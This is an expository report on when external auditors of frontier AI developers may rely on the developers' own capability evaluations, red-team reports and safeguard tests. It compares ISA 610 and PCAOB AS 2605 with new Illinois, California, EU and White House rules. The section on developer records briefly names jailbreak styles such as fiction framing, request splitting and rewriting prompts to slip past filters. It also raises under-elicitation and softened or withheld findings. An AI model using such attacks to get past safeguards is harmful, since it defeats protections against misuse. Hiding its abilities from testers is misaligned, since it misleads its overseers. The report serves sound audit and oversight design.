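# When external auditors can rely on an AI developer's internal safety and red-team work

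## External audits of AI developers and the internal work they draw on

In an external audit, an independent person or body examines a company and gives outsiders an opinion. The best-known example is the audit of annual accounts. Managers prepare the financial statements, and an accounting firm gathers evidence about them and reports to shareholders whether they contain a material error, meaning one large enough to change a reader's decision. The auditor alone is responsible for this opinion, though managers remain responsible for the statements. Legislators and researchers have begun to extend this arrangement to developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. In these audits, the auditor examines a safety claim, which is a checkable statement by the developer such as "this model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon".

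Developers test their models for safety risks before release, so they already have much of the evidence an external auditor would want. Financial auditors are in a similar position, since large companies employ internal auditors. An international standard, ISA 610, governs when external auditors may use that internal work and do less testing themselves. The standard was written for audits of financial statements, and whether its rules hold for safety claims is debatable.

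### Evidence, assurance and internal audit

Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to form an opinion. Auditors collect it by reading contracts and records, watching staff at work, questioning managers, writing to a company's bank to confirm a balance, redoing calculations, and repeating procedures that the company has already carried out. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly, or from a source outside the company, generally counts for more than evidence that the company produced, so a bank's letter is stronger evidence than an entry in the company's ledger. The ledger counts for more if the auditor has tested the controls over it, which are the procedures the company uses to prevent or detect its own errors.

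The same ranking applies to a safety test. An auditor who runs the test on the model has direct evidence, which ranks above company-made evidence such as a table of results in the developer's report. The value of that table depends on who ran the test, which version of the model they tested, and how hard they tried to get the model to perform well.

Auditors also offer different levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance is a high level, though short of certainty, and the auditor expresses it as a positive opinion that the financial statements are fairly presented. Limited assurance rests on less work, mostly questions to management and analysis of the figures, and the auditor gives a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. The difference is large when applied to AI. An auditor could say "we found no sign that the safeguards fail" after a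 few interviews, but would need evidence that the safeguards withstood a serious attempt to break them before saying "the safeguards work". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels, in which the auditor relies less on the company's word at higher levels.

An internal audit function is a unit of the company that checks its governance, risk management and controls, and is independent of the work it checks. In a bank, the clerks who reconcile accounts every evening operate a control. The internal auditors later check a sample of those reconciliations for mistakes and report on whether the procedure works, usually to a committee of the board. An external auditor tests the clerks' procedure as a control and may, under certain conditions, use the internal auditors' findings as evidence. The distinction between operating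 a control and auditing it is harder to draw at an AI developer, because the people who test a model often also advise on how to make it safer.

### What a developer's safety staff produce

Before a release, safety staff at a frontier developer typically produce five kinds of record. The claim about biological weapons illustrates what each contributes.

*Capability evaluations* measure what a model can do. For the biological claim, staff might give the model questions on laboratory methods and faulty protocols to correct, then compare its scores with a threshold the company set beforehand. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Efforts to bring out a model's abilities are called elicitation, and a result is hard to interpret without an account of them.

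*Red-team reports* describe attempts to make the model or its safeguards fail. The testers look for any way to get help the model is meant to refuse, such as disguising a request as fiction or splitting it into harmless pieces. One working attack refutes a claim that no such attack exists. If the testers find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so the auditor needs to know how many people tried, for how long, and with what skills and tools.

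*Safeguard tests* check the defences against misuse of a model, such as refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring. The developer may already have conceded that the model has dangerous abilities. Staff typically send a set of harmful requests and count how many get through, then send harmless ones and count how many are wrongly blocked. The results depend heavily on the choice of requests, because a filter that blocks nearly all of a list of crude requests may still fail against an attacker who patiently rewrites each one.

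*Risk reports* assemble these findings into an argument that the remaining danger is acceptable. Their public counterpart is usually the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that organisations use such documents unevenly and that most do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. This gap is a bigger problem for an auditor than a bad test, because there is no test to examine for a scenario that nobody listed.

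*Release decisions* record who approved the model, on what evidence and with what conditions. Most of these records are about what the company's officers did, and only indirectly about how the model behaves.

Auditors can check the five kinds of internal work in different ways. An auditor who has the model and the test questions can rerun a capability evaluation and compare the scores. A red-team exercise is harder to repeat because it depends on the ingenuity of particular people. An auditor can't rerun a release decision, and can only read the minutes and ask whether the approvers had seen the results, including the unfavorable ones.

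### Why the question of reliance arises

The most obvious reason for auditors to use internal work is that the developer has nearly everything they need: the unreleased model, the computing power to run large tests, the logs of earlier tests, and the engineers who know how to draw out the model's abilities. Even an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with nearly an employee's access, works on the developer's systems. Outside assessors have mostly had far less access. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rest on public information and public products, and that developers who open their files tend to do so under one-off contracts, with considerable influence over the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

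Outside audit capacity is also scarce. The same paper lists rapid growth in the number of audit providers among the field's most urgent needs, and suggests subcontracting or consortia where a single auditor lacks the full range of expertise. An accurate conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. An auditor who insisted on repeating every internal test could well finish after the model had changed.

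However, external audits exist because a developer benefits from a finding that its model is safe, while its own staff choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into them and write up the results. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess their own work, given the record of that practice in other industries. They also complain that public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds beyond those conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain if audits become normal. But readers can check for themselves whether a system card gives the conditions of each test, so this complaint does not depend on the contributors' motives.

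Auditors of AI developers have less settled standards to work from than financial auditors, whose accounting rules fix in advance much of what a company must measure and how. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing standards for AI risk management mostly date from before frontier models and address narrow systems, and that the science has not reached a stable consensus. An auditor who wants to use a developer's biological evaluation must therefore establish both that the staff ran the test properly and that it was the right test for the claim, since skilled and honest staff could still run the wrong test. This is presumably why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, rather than only validating those the company selected.

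External auditors do not have the resources to repeat all of a developer's internal safety and red-team work, but if they accept all of it without checking, they merely endorse the developer's own report.

### What the laws and the White House Accord require

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the summer of 2026. Of the three states with frontier AI safety laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies,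 whichever is later. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended.

The audit rules described here come from the engrossed bill, the version prepared for a vote in the legislature, of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same dates, auditing standards and review of internal controls in the enacted law. Under the bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor receives all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may forbid copying or insist on review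 at its own premises. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit method and the nature of the information reviewed, so a reader could learn, unless redactions hide it, how much the auditor relied on the developer's own material.

The audit clause contains no rule on whether the auditor may use the developer's tests in place of new ones. It does require audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may imply such a rule. In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are an established set of rules for auditing financial statements, and they include a section on using the work of internal auditors. The bill does not define the phrase. A lawyer could argue that the section on internal auditors applies to AI audits as well, or that rules for financial statements fit safety tests so poorly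 that the legislature must have meant only general good practice. Until a court or an agency interprets the phrase, an auditor in Illinois has little guidance on the question.

How much reliance on the developer's work matters depends on what the auditor has to establish. The audit covers compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. Part of the audit is procedural. The auditor checks whether the company published a framework, assessed its models against the framework's thresholds, and reviewed the results before deployment. The developer's test records are what is being audited here, so the auditor must read them in any case. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. To judge whether a statement about a model's danger is false, an auditor needs evidence about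 the model itself, either from its own tests or from the developer's, and so must decide whether it can rely on the developer's tests.

California added two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate people who offer AI audits but don't require developers to undergo them. The first, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" to join a state registry from 2029. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not evaluate work that it materially designed or carried out for the client, and may not assign to the audit anyone who was materially responsible for the audit's subject at the client in the preceding 12 months. The report must disclose material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access.

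AB 1405 has no rule on using the developer's own tests either. Registered auditors in general must follow widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist. Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's requirements on reports and independence by following their profession's rules, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which address the use of internal auditors' work. An accounting firm would therefore have a rule on reliance to follow, while a specialist AI laboratory on the same registry might have none.

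The other Californian law, SB 813, directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to engage one. It also tells the agency to avoid duplicate obligations by accepting, where practicable, existing reports and audits that meet the same requirements. This reduces paperwork but sets no test for whether an auditor should believe a developer's results. A separate criterion requires the organisation to reach its conclusions free of the assessed party's control. This is more relevant to reliance, since an auditor who sees only the tests that a developer chose to share has let the developer shape the conclusion.

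New York's RAISE Act imposes safety duties on frontier developers but, unlike the Illinois statute, does not require an independent audit, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in comparing the two. The Act therefore does not need rules on what an auditor may rely on.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to letting qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing, unless the model is comparable in safety to one that has already gone through the process or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In those cases the developer can use its internal tests alone. This differs from an auditor's reliance on internal work because no outsider checks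 the work before it counts.

The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls over its models, empower an internal team to ensure that those controls operate as intended, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from all of them. This arrangement closely resembles corporate auditing. The external assessor is to judge "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is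 almost exactly the question the internal team must answer.

The quoted commitments leave open whether external assessors may rely on a developer's internal work. The Accord's phrase "independent assessments" could mean new tests or only a new judgment on existing ones. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves standards and best practices to regular meetings of the companies. The companies under audit would therefore write any rule on reliance that came out of those meetings. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

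These texts will soon give auditors mandates and, in places, rights of access, but they do not settle under what conditions a developer's internal work may reduce the testing that the external auditor must do. That question will affect most of the auditors' daily work.

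## The auditing rules for using internal auditors' work

For decades, financial auditors have had written rules on using internal auditors' work. The international rules are in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 610 (Revised 2013), *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under this standard, the auditor decides, in order, whether the company has an internal audit function whose work is relevant to the audit, whether that function is good enough, how much of its work to use, and whether the work holds up when checked. If the answer at any point is bad, the auditor stops the process or goes back a step.

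In a hypothetical case, a retailer keeps its stock in sixty warehouses, and its internal auditors watched the year-end count at forty of them. The external auditor has to form an opinion on the stock figure in the annual accounts, and would attend twenty-five of the counts if there were no internal work to use.

### Whether there is any work to use

ISA 610 applies only if the company has an internal audit function. The auditor still need not apply it if the function's activities have no bearing on the audit, or if a preliminary look at the function gives little reason to use its work. For example, the retailer's internal auditors may also have studied how the company schedules its lorries, which does not help the auditor check the stock figure. A unit with another title, or an outside contractor, can count as an internal audit function if it has the right characteristics, but staff who run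 the company's operations ordinarily cannot.

Paragraph 3 of ISA 610 lets the auditor do all the testing directly, however good the internal work is. A client that has spent heavily on its own tests therefore can't cite the standard to demand a shorter audit.

The standard covers the use of internal work as evidence that partly replaces tests the external auditor would otherwise run. A separate standard on assessing risks, ISA 315, covers the use of internal auditors as a source of information. It requires the external auditor to learn what the internal audit function does and to question its members when working out where the accounts may be wrong. If they mention that stock keeps going missing from one warehouse, the external auditor can test that warehouse more thoroughly without first deciding whether the internal team is objective. The same distinction would help at an AI developer,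 where an auditor who refuses to accept a red team's clean results can still follow up the failures that the team reports.

### The three conditions

The auditor next evaluates the function's objectivity, competence and approach. Objectivity is the ability to work without letting bias, conflicts of interest or other people's influence override professional judgment, and the auditor assesses it from the function's place in the organisation and its policies. Competence is the knowledge and skill the function as a whole needs for its tasks. A systematic and disciplined approach means the function plans, supervises, reviews and documents its work under quality control. Under paragraph 16, the auditor may not use the function's work if any of these is inadequate.

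The rule is strict because internal auditors who lack objectivity, skill or proper records can't give an outsider reliable evidence, however strong they are in the other two. Suppose the retailer's internal auditors report that all forty counts were accurate. If they answer to a manager whose bonus depends on the stock figure, they might have written the same report whatever they saw, and greater skill would only make a slanted report harder to detect. If they are honest but have never learned that thieves hide missing stock behind empty boxes, they would report accurate counts whether or not stock was missing. If they kept no record of which shelves they checked, the external auditor cannot tell whether to believe them.

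Under paragraph A9, strong protection for objectivity cannot make up for insufficient competence, or the reverse. Above the minimum for both, the paragraph lets the auditor use the work of a more objective and competent internal audit function more heavily and in more areas, but there is no formula for how much.

Unlike objectivity and competence, discipline is treated at this stage as either present or absent. Paragraphs 18 and 24 direct the auditor to use less of the internal auditors' work, or check it more thoroughly, as objectivity or competence weakens, but they don't mention discipline. The auditor examines discipline again later, in the working papers for the particular tests.

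External auditors can weigh factors against each other within a single condition. According to paragraph A13, reporting to management is a significant threat to an internal audit function's objectivity, but other arrangements can together reduce the threat to an acceptable level. Direct access to the board and board control over the internal auditors' pay would help. A finding that objectivity is inadequate overall rules out using the work, but a poor reporting line alone does not require that finding. The external auditor makes this judgment, and one who is under pressure to cut costs could reach the convenient answer.

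The external auditor's firm can also create the problem by providing the client's internal audit service, because the audit team may then accept the results with less scepticism than it would show towards strangers' work. The accountants' code of ethics calls this a self-review threat and prohibits the arrangement in certain circumstances. An AI evaluator that helped a developer design its safety tests and later audited the results would be in the same position. California's AB 1405 forbids this for registered auditors.

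### How much of the work the auditor may use

Internal work that meets the three conditions is eligible for use, and the external auditor then compares it with the audit plan. At the retailer, the external auditor asks whether the internal auditors visited the right warehouses, on dates close enough to the year end, and checked what the external auditor needs to know. The IAASB's guidance gives examples of usable work, including tests of whether controls operate, observation of stock counts, tracing transactions through the accounting system, and tests of compliance with regulations. Two careful people would usually reach the same answer on most of these tasks.

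Under paragraph 18, the external auditor must make all significant judgments. The auditor must also use less of the internal auditors' work as the procedures require more judgment, as the risk of a material error rises, and as the internal audit function's objectivity or competence declines. Watching staff count cartons takes little judgment, so the auditor might attend ten counts instead of twenty-five and accept the internal auditors' observations for others. Deciding whether last winter's unsold coats are still worth what the company paid for them takes a great deal of judgment, and a mistake could inflate the year's profit, so the auditor would do that work directly. For a significant risk, one serious enough to need special attention, paragraph A21 restricts the use of internal auditors' work to procedures that involve limited judgment.

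After the external auditor has decided how much internal work to use in each area, paragraph 19 requires them to evaluate whether the total planned use would still leave them sufficiently involved in the audit. They need to be because they alone are responsible for the opinion. Without this step, an auditor could make a dozen defensible decisions to use internal work and end up seeing very little first-hand.

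The standard sets no percentage for the external auditor's sufficient involvement. A fixed minimum would be easier for a regulator to enforce, but an auditor could meet it by repeating the easiest tests and leaving the difficult ones to the client. The open wording avoids this, though two honest auditors may disagree about what is sufficient. The auditor must also tell those charged with governance, usually the board or its audit committee, how the audit will use internal work, so directors can object.

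### Checking the work and recording the decision

After evaluating the internal audit function, the auditor must evaluate the work itself, because a good function can still send an inexperienced team to one warehouse. Paragraphs 21 to 25 require the auditor to discuss the planned use with the internal auditors, read their reports, and test the body of work as a whole. The auditor has to establish that the internal auditors planned, performed, supervised, reviewed and documented the work properly, that they gathered enough evidence for their conclusions, and that their reports match their results. The testing must include some reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out procedures to validate the internal auditors' conclusions.

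Comparing reports with results would be useful in an AI audit. If the test logs were complete, an auditor could check the system card against them to find out whether the company had softened or withheld bad findings.

Suppose the external auditor examines the stock at three warehouses and finds errors at two of them that the internal auditors missed. These errors cast doubt on the two counts and on the competence of the internal auditors who observed them. Paragraph 25 requires the external auditor to reconsider its assessment of the internal audit function and how much of the function's work it plans to use. The external auditor might attend more counts, or conclude that the function lacks sufficient competence, in which case none of its work can be used as evidence.

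Paragraph 36 requires an auditor who uses internal work to document the evaluation of the three conditions, the nature and extent of the work used and the basis for that decision, and the procedures used to check the work. A later reviewer can then see whether the auditor considered the difficult points or simply wrote down that the function was adequate. Because so much of the procedure depends on judgment, this record is the main safeguard against auditors settling for the convenient answer.

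### The American rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, has its own rule on internal auditors, AS 2605. The current text is in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, a booklet for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. AS 2605 follows a sequence similar to that of ISA 610, in which the auditor learns what the internal auditors do, assesses their competence and objectivity, decides how far their work can affect the audit, and tests some of it.

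Under AS 2605, how much the auditor must test directly depends on the size of the amounts, the risk of error, and the subjectivity of the evidence. For material amounts where the risk or the subjectivity is high, internal auditors' work "cannot alone reduce audit risk to an acceptable level". Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. The auditor must therefore directly test matters such as valuations that depend on significant estimates and the disclosure of dealings with related parties. For less material amounts where the risk or the subjectivity is low, the auditor may conclude after considering the internal work that direct testing "may not be necessary". The PCAOB gives the existence of prepaid assets as an example.

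AS 2605 lists supervision, documented procedures and the quality of working papers among the signs of competence, and does not make discipline a separate condition. A highly skilled but disorganised team would fail outright under ISA 610, whereas an American auditor could weigh its poor records against its qualifications and experience. This difference could matter for AI red teams, because some of their work is closer to research than to routine testing.

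The American rule, AS 2605, is also looser on the riskiest items. For a significant risk, ISA 610 lets the external auditor use internal auditors' work only for procedures that involve limited judgment. AS 2605 lets the external auditor consider internal auditors' results even on highly subjective matters, as long as the external auditor also tests those matters directly. AS 2605 has no counterpart to paragraph 19 of ISA 610, which requires external auditors to check that they are sufficiently involved in the audit overall. It also doesn't list which documents to keep, because the PCAOB has a general standard on audit documentation.

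Another American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, applies when the auditor also gives an opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting. It allows the auditor to use tests by internal auditors, other company staff, and third parties working under the direction of management or the audit committee. Many of these people would not count as an internal audit function under ISA 610, which would treat their procedures as controls for the auditor to test. Under AS 2201, the auditor should still not use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent, or low competence, however objective. Staff whose core job is testing or compliance are normally more competent and objective than others. The auditor has to do more of the work personally as the risk attached to a control rises.

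AS 2201 is the closest American precedent for using the work of a red team that does not qualify as an internal audit function, but it covers only evidence about controls. By analogy, it might let an AI developer's auditor use such a team's tests of whether a misuse filter works. It would not support using the team's finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because that finding is about the model, not a control.

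In the Illinois bill, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which apply to companies the PCAOB doesn't oversee. The Institute's section on internal auditors follows ISA 610 closely and has the same three conditions. If that section governs AI audits, auditors in Illinois will have to apply the international test, which makes discipline a separate requirement.

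### Responsibility for the opinion

Under paragraph 11 of ISA 610, the external auditor has sole responsibility for the opinion, and using internal auditors' work does not reduce it. If the retailer's stock figure is badly wrong because the internal auditors missed a theft, the external auditor has still issued a wrong opinion and can't pass the blame to them. The IAASB notes that internal auditors are not independent of the company in the way the external auditor has to be, even when they carry out the same procedures. Much of the rest of the standard follows from this sole responsibility. It requires the external auditor to decide personally where the risks are and whether the tests were sufficient, which are among the significant judgments that internal auditors may not make under paragraph A19.

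The American position is the same. AS 2605 does not let an external auditor divide responsibility with internal auditors. The PCAOB's *AS 1206* sometimes lets an auditor divide responsibility with another accounting firm that audited part of the business, and say in the report which firm is responsible for what. Unlike internal auditors, that firm is independent of the client and takes responsibility for its own audit.

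Neither ISA 610 nor AS 2605 explicitly allows or forbids the auditor to mention internal auditors in the published audit report. In a similar case, the PCAOB's rule is that an auditor who takes over a client should not cite the previous auditor's work as part of the basis for the new opinion. By the same reasoning, a sentence suggesting that the internal auditors share responsibility would be improper. A plain description of whose tests the auditor used would not obviously break either standard, but neither requires one. ISA 610 requires the auditor to give this information to the board, so shareholders may never learn how much of the evidence came from the company's own staff.

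The Illinois bill's reporting rule gives readers more than this and seems better for AI safety, because shareholders have a board to look after their interests, while the people a dangerous model could harm have no representative who receives the auditor's plan.

### The 2013 revision and the rules in 2026

The IAASB revised ISA 610 because internal auditing had changed. According to the project history in the IAASB's *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, people who commented on an earlier redraft said the standard needed to reflect the current state of internal auditing. The board approved a revision project in March 2009. Its questions included whether internal auditors' knowledge of the organisation and expertise in risk and control could make the external audit more efficient and effective, and how internal audit fits within a company's internal controls. Paragraph 10 of the final standard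 addresses the second question by treating procedures similar to internal audit's as controls unless an objective, competent and disciplined function performs them.

The IAASB's *Proposed International Standards on Auditing* (2010) proposed revisions to ISA 610 and ISA 315 and invited comments until November 2010. The IAASB delayed its rules on direct assistance, in which internal auditors carry out procedures under the external auditor's supervision, because the accountants' ethics code appeared inconsistent with the practice. It waited until the ethics board had dealt with its definition of the audit team. ISA 610 allows for national bans on direct assistance, such as the one Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB (2013), imposes to preserve the auditor's independence.

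Efficiency was therefore one motive for the revision, but the standard's requirements also aim to prevent "over or undue use" of internal auditors' work (paragraph 11). Because any use saves the auditor time, the standard allows it only if the auditor meets detailed duties to check and document.

The IAASB's project history lists no project to revise ISA 610 after 2013. The text of AS 2605 is older. It took effect for audits of periods ending after 15 December 1991, and the PCAOB adopted it in 2003 as one of its interim standards. Recent amendments have mainly aligned its wording with newer standards, including one on confirming balances with banks and customers. The PCAOB's list of standards with new versions due on 15 December 2026 includes AS 2201 but not AS 2605, and the changes to AS 2201 do not change its paragraphs on using other people's work.

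In June 2026 the PCAOB (2026) asked for public comment on its future priorities but did not list the use of internal auditors among its potential focus areas. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, objected in *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026). The IIA argued that AS 2605 remains substantially in its 2003 form, although the IIA's own standards were replaced in full from January 2025. It added that the gap between AS 2605 and ISA 610 leads to inconsistent practice within global audit firms that work under both, and that AS 2605 offers no framework for judging internal evidence produced with the help of technology. The IIA accepts that "reliance is not delegation" and that the external auditor's responsibility would not change.

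As a remedy, the IIA's *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605* proposes, paragraph by paragraph, that auditors judge an internal audit function by whether it conforms to the IIA's own standards. These require an outside assessment of the function's quality at least once every five years. The IIA has an interest in this proposal, since it writes the standards and awards the profession's main certificate. AS 2605 already allows auditors to use professional standards as criteria and to consider a recent external quality review. A four-year-old review is also weak evidence about tests that a team ran last month, which is why both auditing standards require the auditor to check the work itself. The complaint about technology is stronger, particularly for AI developers, whose red teams often work with software that generates and scores attacks.

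### Assurance on subjects other than accounts

Neither ISA 610 nor AS 2605 directly governs an audit of an AI safety claim, but American standard-setters have extended the test to other subjects before. Under the wording of the PCAOB's AT Section 601, paragraph 44, that applied until the end of 2016, a practitioner examining whether a company complied with specified requirements should consider the auditing guidance on internal auditors when addressing their competence and objectivity. Such an examination is similar to the Illinois audit.

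The IAASB has done the same internationally. ISAE 3000 (Revised) is its general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical accounts, and ISSA 5000 is its newer standard for sustainability reports. Both allow the practitioner to use an internal audit function's work after evaluating the function's objectivity, competence and discipline, and whether the work is adequate for the engagement. An accounting firm reporting on a developer's safety claims under ISAE 3000 would therefore apply much the same conditions as in an audit of accounts, though the standard states them more briefly and with less guidance.

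ISAE 3000 also requires the practitioner to decide whether the criteria for measuring the subject are suitable. At an AI developer, the practitioner would therefore have to judge the company's choice of test and threshold as well as the team that applied them.

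## What happened when outside auditors relied on internal work in other fields

ISA 610 and the American rules are based on the assumptions that internal auditors' work can save the external auditor effort, and that external auditors will rely on it less when the internal audit function lacks objectivity or competence. Accounting researchers have tested both assumptions since the 1970s, mostly by analysing audit fees or by asking practising auditors to plan the audit of an imaginary company. Audits of large online platforms in the European Union and the certification of aircraft in the United States are closer to AI safety than financial audits are. In the aircraft case, a regulator let a manufacturer's own employees approve much of the design.

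### Does internal work make the external audit cheaper?

Audit firms rarely publish the hours they spend on a client, so researchers usually study the fee. They predict it from the company's size, complexity and risk, then check whether companies whose internal auditors contribute more pay less than predicted. *The Contribution of Internal Audit as a Determinant of External Audit Fees* (Felix, Gramling and Maletta, 2001) applied this method to 70 Fortune 1000 companies and found that the internal auditors' contribution was a significant determinant of the fee.

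*The Relationship Between Internal Auditing and External Audit Fees* (Al-Hajri, 2017) measured the contribution in the same way in Kuwait, by asking external auditors what percentage of their audit the client's internal auditors had done. Fees were lower where the percentage was higher. But only 35 audits had complete data and the model had nine explanatory variables, so a few more cases could have changed the estimate. In a sample of 53 Hong Kong companies, *Internal audit department characteristics/activities and audit fees* (Ho and Hutchinson, 2010) also found lower fees where the internal audit department was larger or gave external auditors freer access to its working papers.

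Other studies, however, linked internal audit to higher audit fees. Al-Hajri's review includes two of them, one of 401 Australian audits and one of 130 companies in New Zealand. *Internal audit and audit fees*, a follow-up to the Australian study, covered the 300 largest public companies. It confirmed that companies with an internal audit function paid higher fees, and found that the link had strengthened since 2000.

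The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. A company that sets up an internal audit function may care more about oversight, and so buy a more thorough external audit too. Felix and colleagues asked how much of the external audit the internal auditors had done, which is closer to reliance. The two measures can give opposite results within one study. *The effect of internal audit function quality and internal audit contribution*, by Mat Zain, Zaman and Mohamed, found higher fees where the internal audit function was of higher quality. According to Al-Hajri's review, the same researchers found lower fees where internal auditors contributed more to the external audit. An AI developer should therefore not expect a shorter audit just because it has an excellent safety team. Any saving would have to come from internal work that replaces a test the auditor had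 planned.

The most useful study for AI audits is *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2011). It used data from the Institute of Internal Auditors to build measures based on the American auditing standard of the time. When internal auditors contributed more, external audit fees tended to be lower than the company's other features predicted. But the study found this association only for direct assistance, which the external auditor supervises, and not for reliance on work that the internal auditors had already finished.

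The working papers of one of the four largest audit firms suggest why. According to *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* (2005), heavier reliance on internal audit did not significantly change the kind or amount of evidence that external auditors gathered, after adjusting for the risk of error. It did lead them to move work from the year end to earlier in the year. An auditor who uses a finished test still has to assess the people who ran it, read their files and repeat some of their procedures, which may take up much of the time the test saved.

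Prawitt and colleagues found no saving from relying on work that was already finished, and a red-team report completed before the auditor arrives is work of that kind. An auditor might save more by designing tests and watching the developer's engineers run them. However, some countries ban the equivalent practice in financial audits, and the auditor would have to be able to recognise a half-hearted attempt to bring out a model's abilities.

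Fees are also an imperfect measure of effort, because an audit firm can do less work and charge the same. Silva, Inácio and Vieira surveyed 131 external auditors in Portugal and 149 in Spain. They found that the Spanish auditors planned fewer hours and tests when they used internal audit but did not charge less. The Portuguese auditors reported no significant effect on tests or fees.

Speed may matter more than cost to an AI developer that is waiting to release a model. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2012) found that external audits were completed with shorter delays where internal auditors assisted. But in AI, doing the work earlier means testing an earlier version of the model. A financial auditor who tests a control in October has to show that it still worked in December. An AI auditor would have to show that a safety result still held after further training and new safeguards, which could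 require repeating much of the testing.

### Do auditors respond to objectivity and competence?

External auditors in experiments generally respond to the conditions in the standards. In *External auditor reliance on the work of the internal audit function*, Al-Sukker, Ross and colleagues gave 35 senior auditors in Jordan hypothetical cases that varied the internal auditors' objectivity, competence and work performance in every combination. Objectivity had the most influence on the decision to rely, followed closely by competence and then by performance. The effect of objectivity also depended on the level of competence, and vice versa. This fits the rule that skill cannot make up for a lack of objectivity, although the study covered only 35 auditors in one country.

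More than half of companies with an internal audit function use it to train future managers, according to Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), who found that external auditors charged these companies higher fees. In an experiment to find out why, the same researchers found that external auditors considered such internal auditors no less competent but less objective, presumably because people who expect to join management soon have a reason not to offend it. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a red team whose members usually move on to the product groups whose models they have been testing.

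Managers were more willing to act on recommendations from internal auditors who were being groomed for management, according to a survey of 355 heads of internal audit and two experiments with executives (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2018). Grooming safety staff for management can thus make a safety team more influential with its own managers but less credible to outsiders.

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2016) found that companies paid higher external audit fees when they tied internal auditors' pay to company performance, and the link was stronger for stock and options than for cash bonuses. They expected this because external auditors would see such pay as a threat to objectivity, rely less on the internal auditors' work and do more themselves. An auditor who reasoned the same way would do more direct testing if an AI developer's red-teamers held its shares, even without any sign that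 the shares had influenced a result.

*Internal Audit Sourcing Arrangements and Reliance by External Auditors* (2011) reports that external auditors relied more on internal audit work when an outside firm did some or all of it than when it was done entirely in-house, but relied less when the outside firm also sold the client tax services. In an experiment with 89 experienced auditors, Brandon (2010) found that auditors saw an outside provider as less objective when it also sold the client other services, and that using different staff for the two jobs softened the effect. Stewart and Munro (2009), in *External auditors' reliance on internal audit*, found that consulting on the financial reporting system also affected how far external auditors relied on internal auditors. A red-teaming firm that also sells safeguards to the developer would raise the same doubt about its objectivity.

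External auditors may be right to worry about internal auditors' advisory work. Brody, Haynes and White (2014) asked internal and external auditors to judge how likely it was that the inventory of a company being acquired was obsolete. Internal auditors consulting for the buyer, which would prefer a low valuation, thought obsolescence more likely than those consulting for the seller did. External auditors gave similar answers whichever side they advised. Deciding whether a red team's partial success against a safeguard amounts to a serious failure also takes judgment, and safety staff who have advised on a release may be tempted to judge the result leniently.

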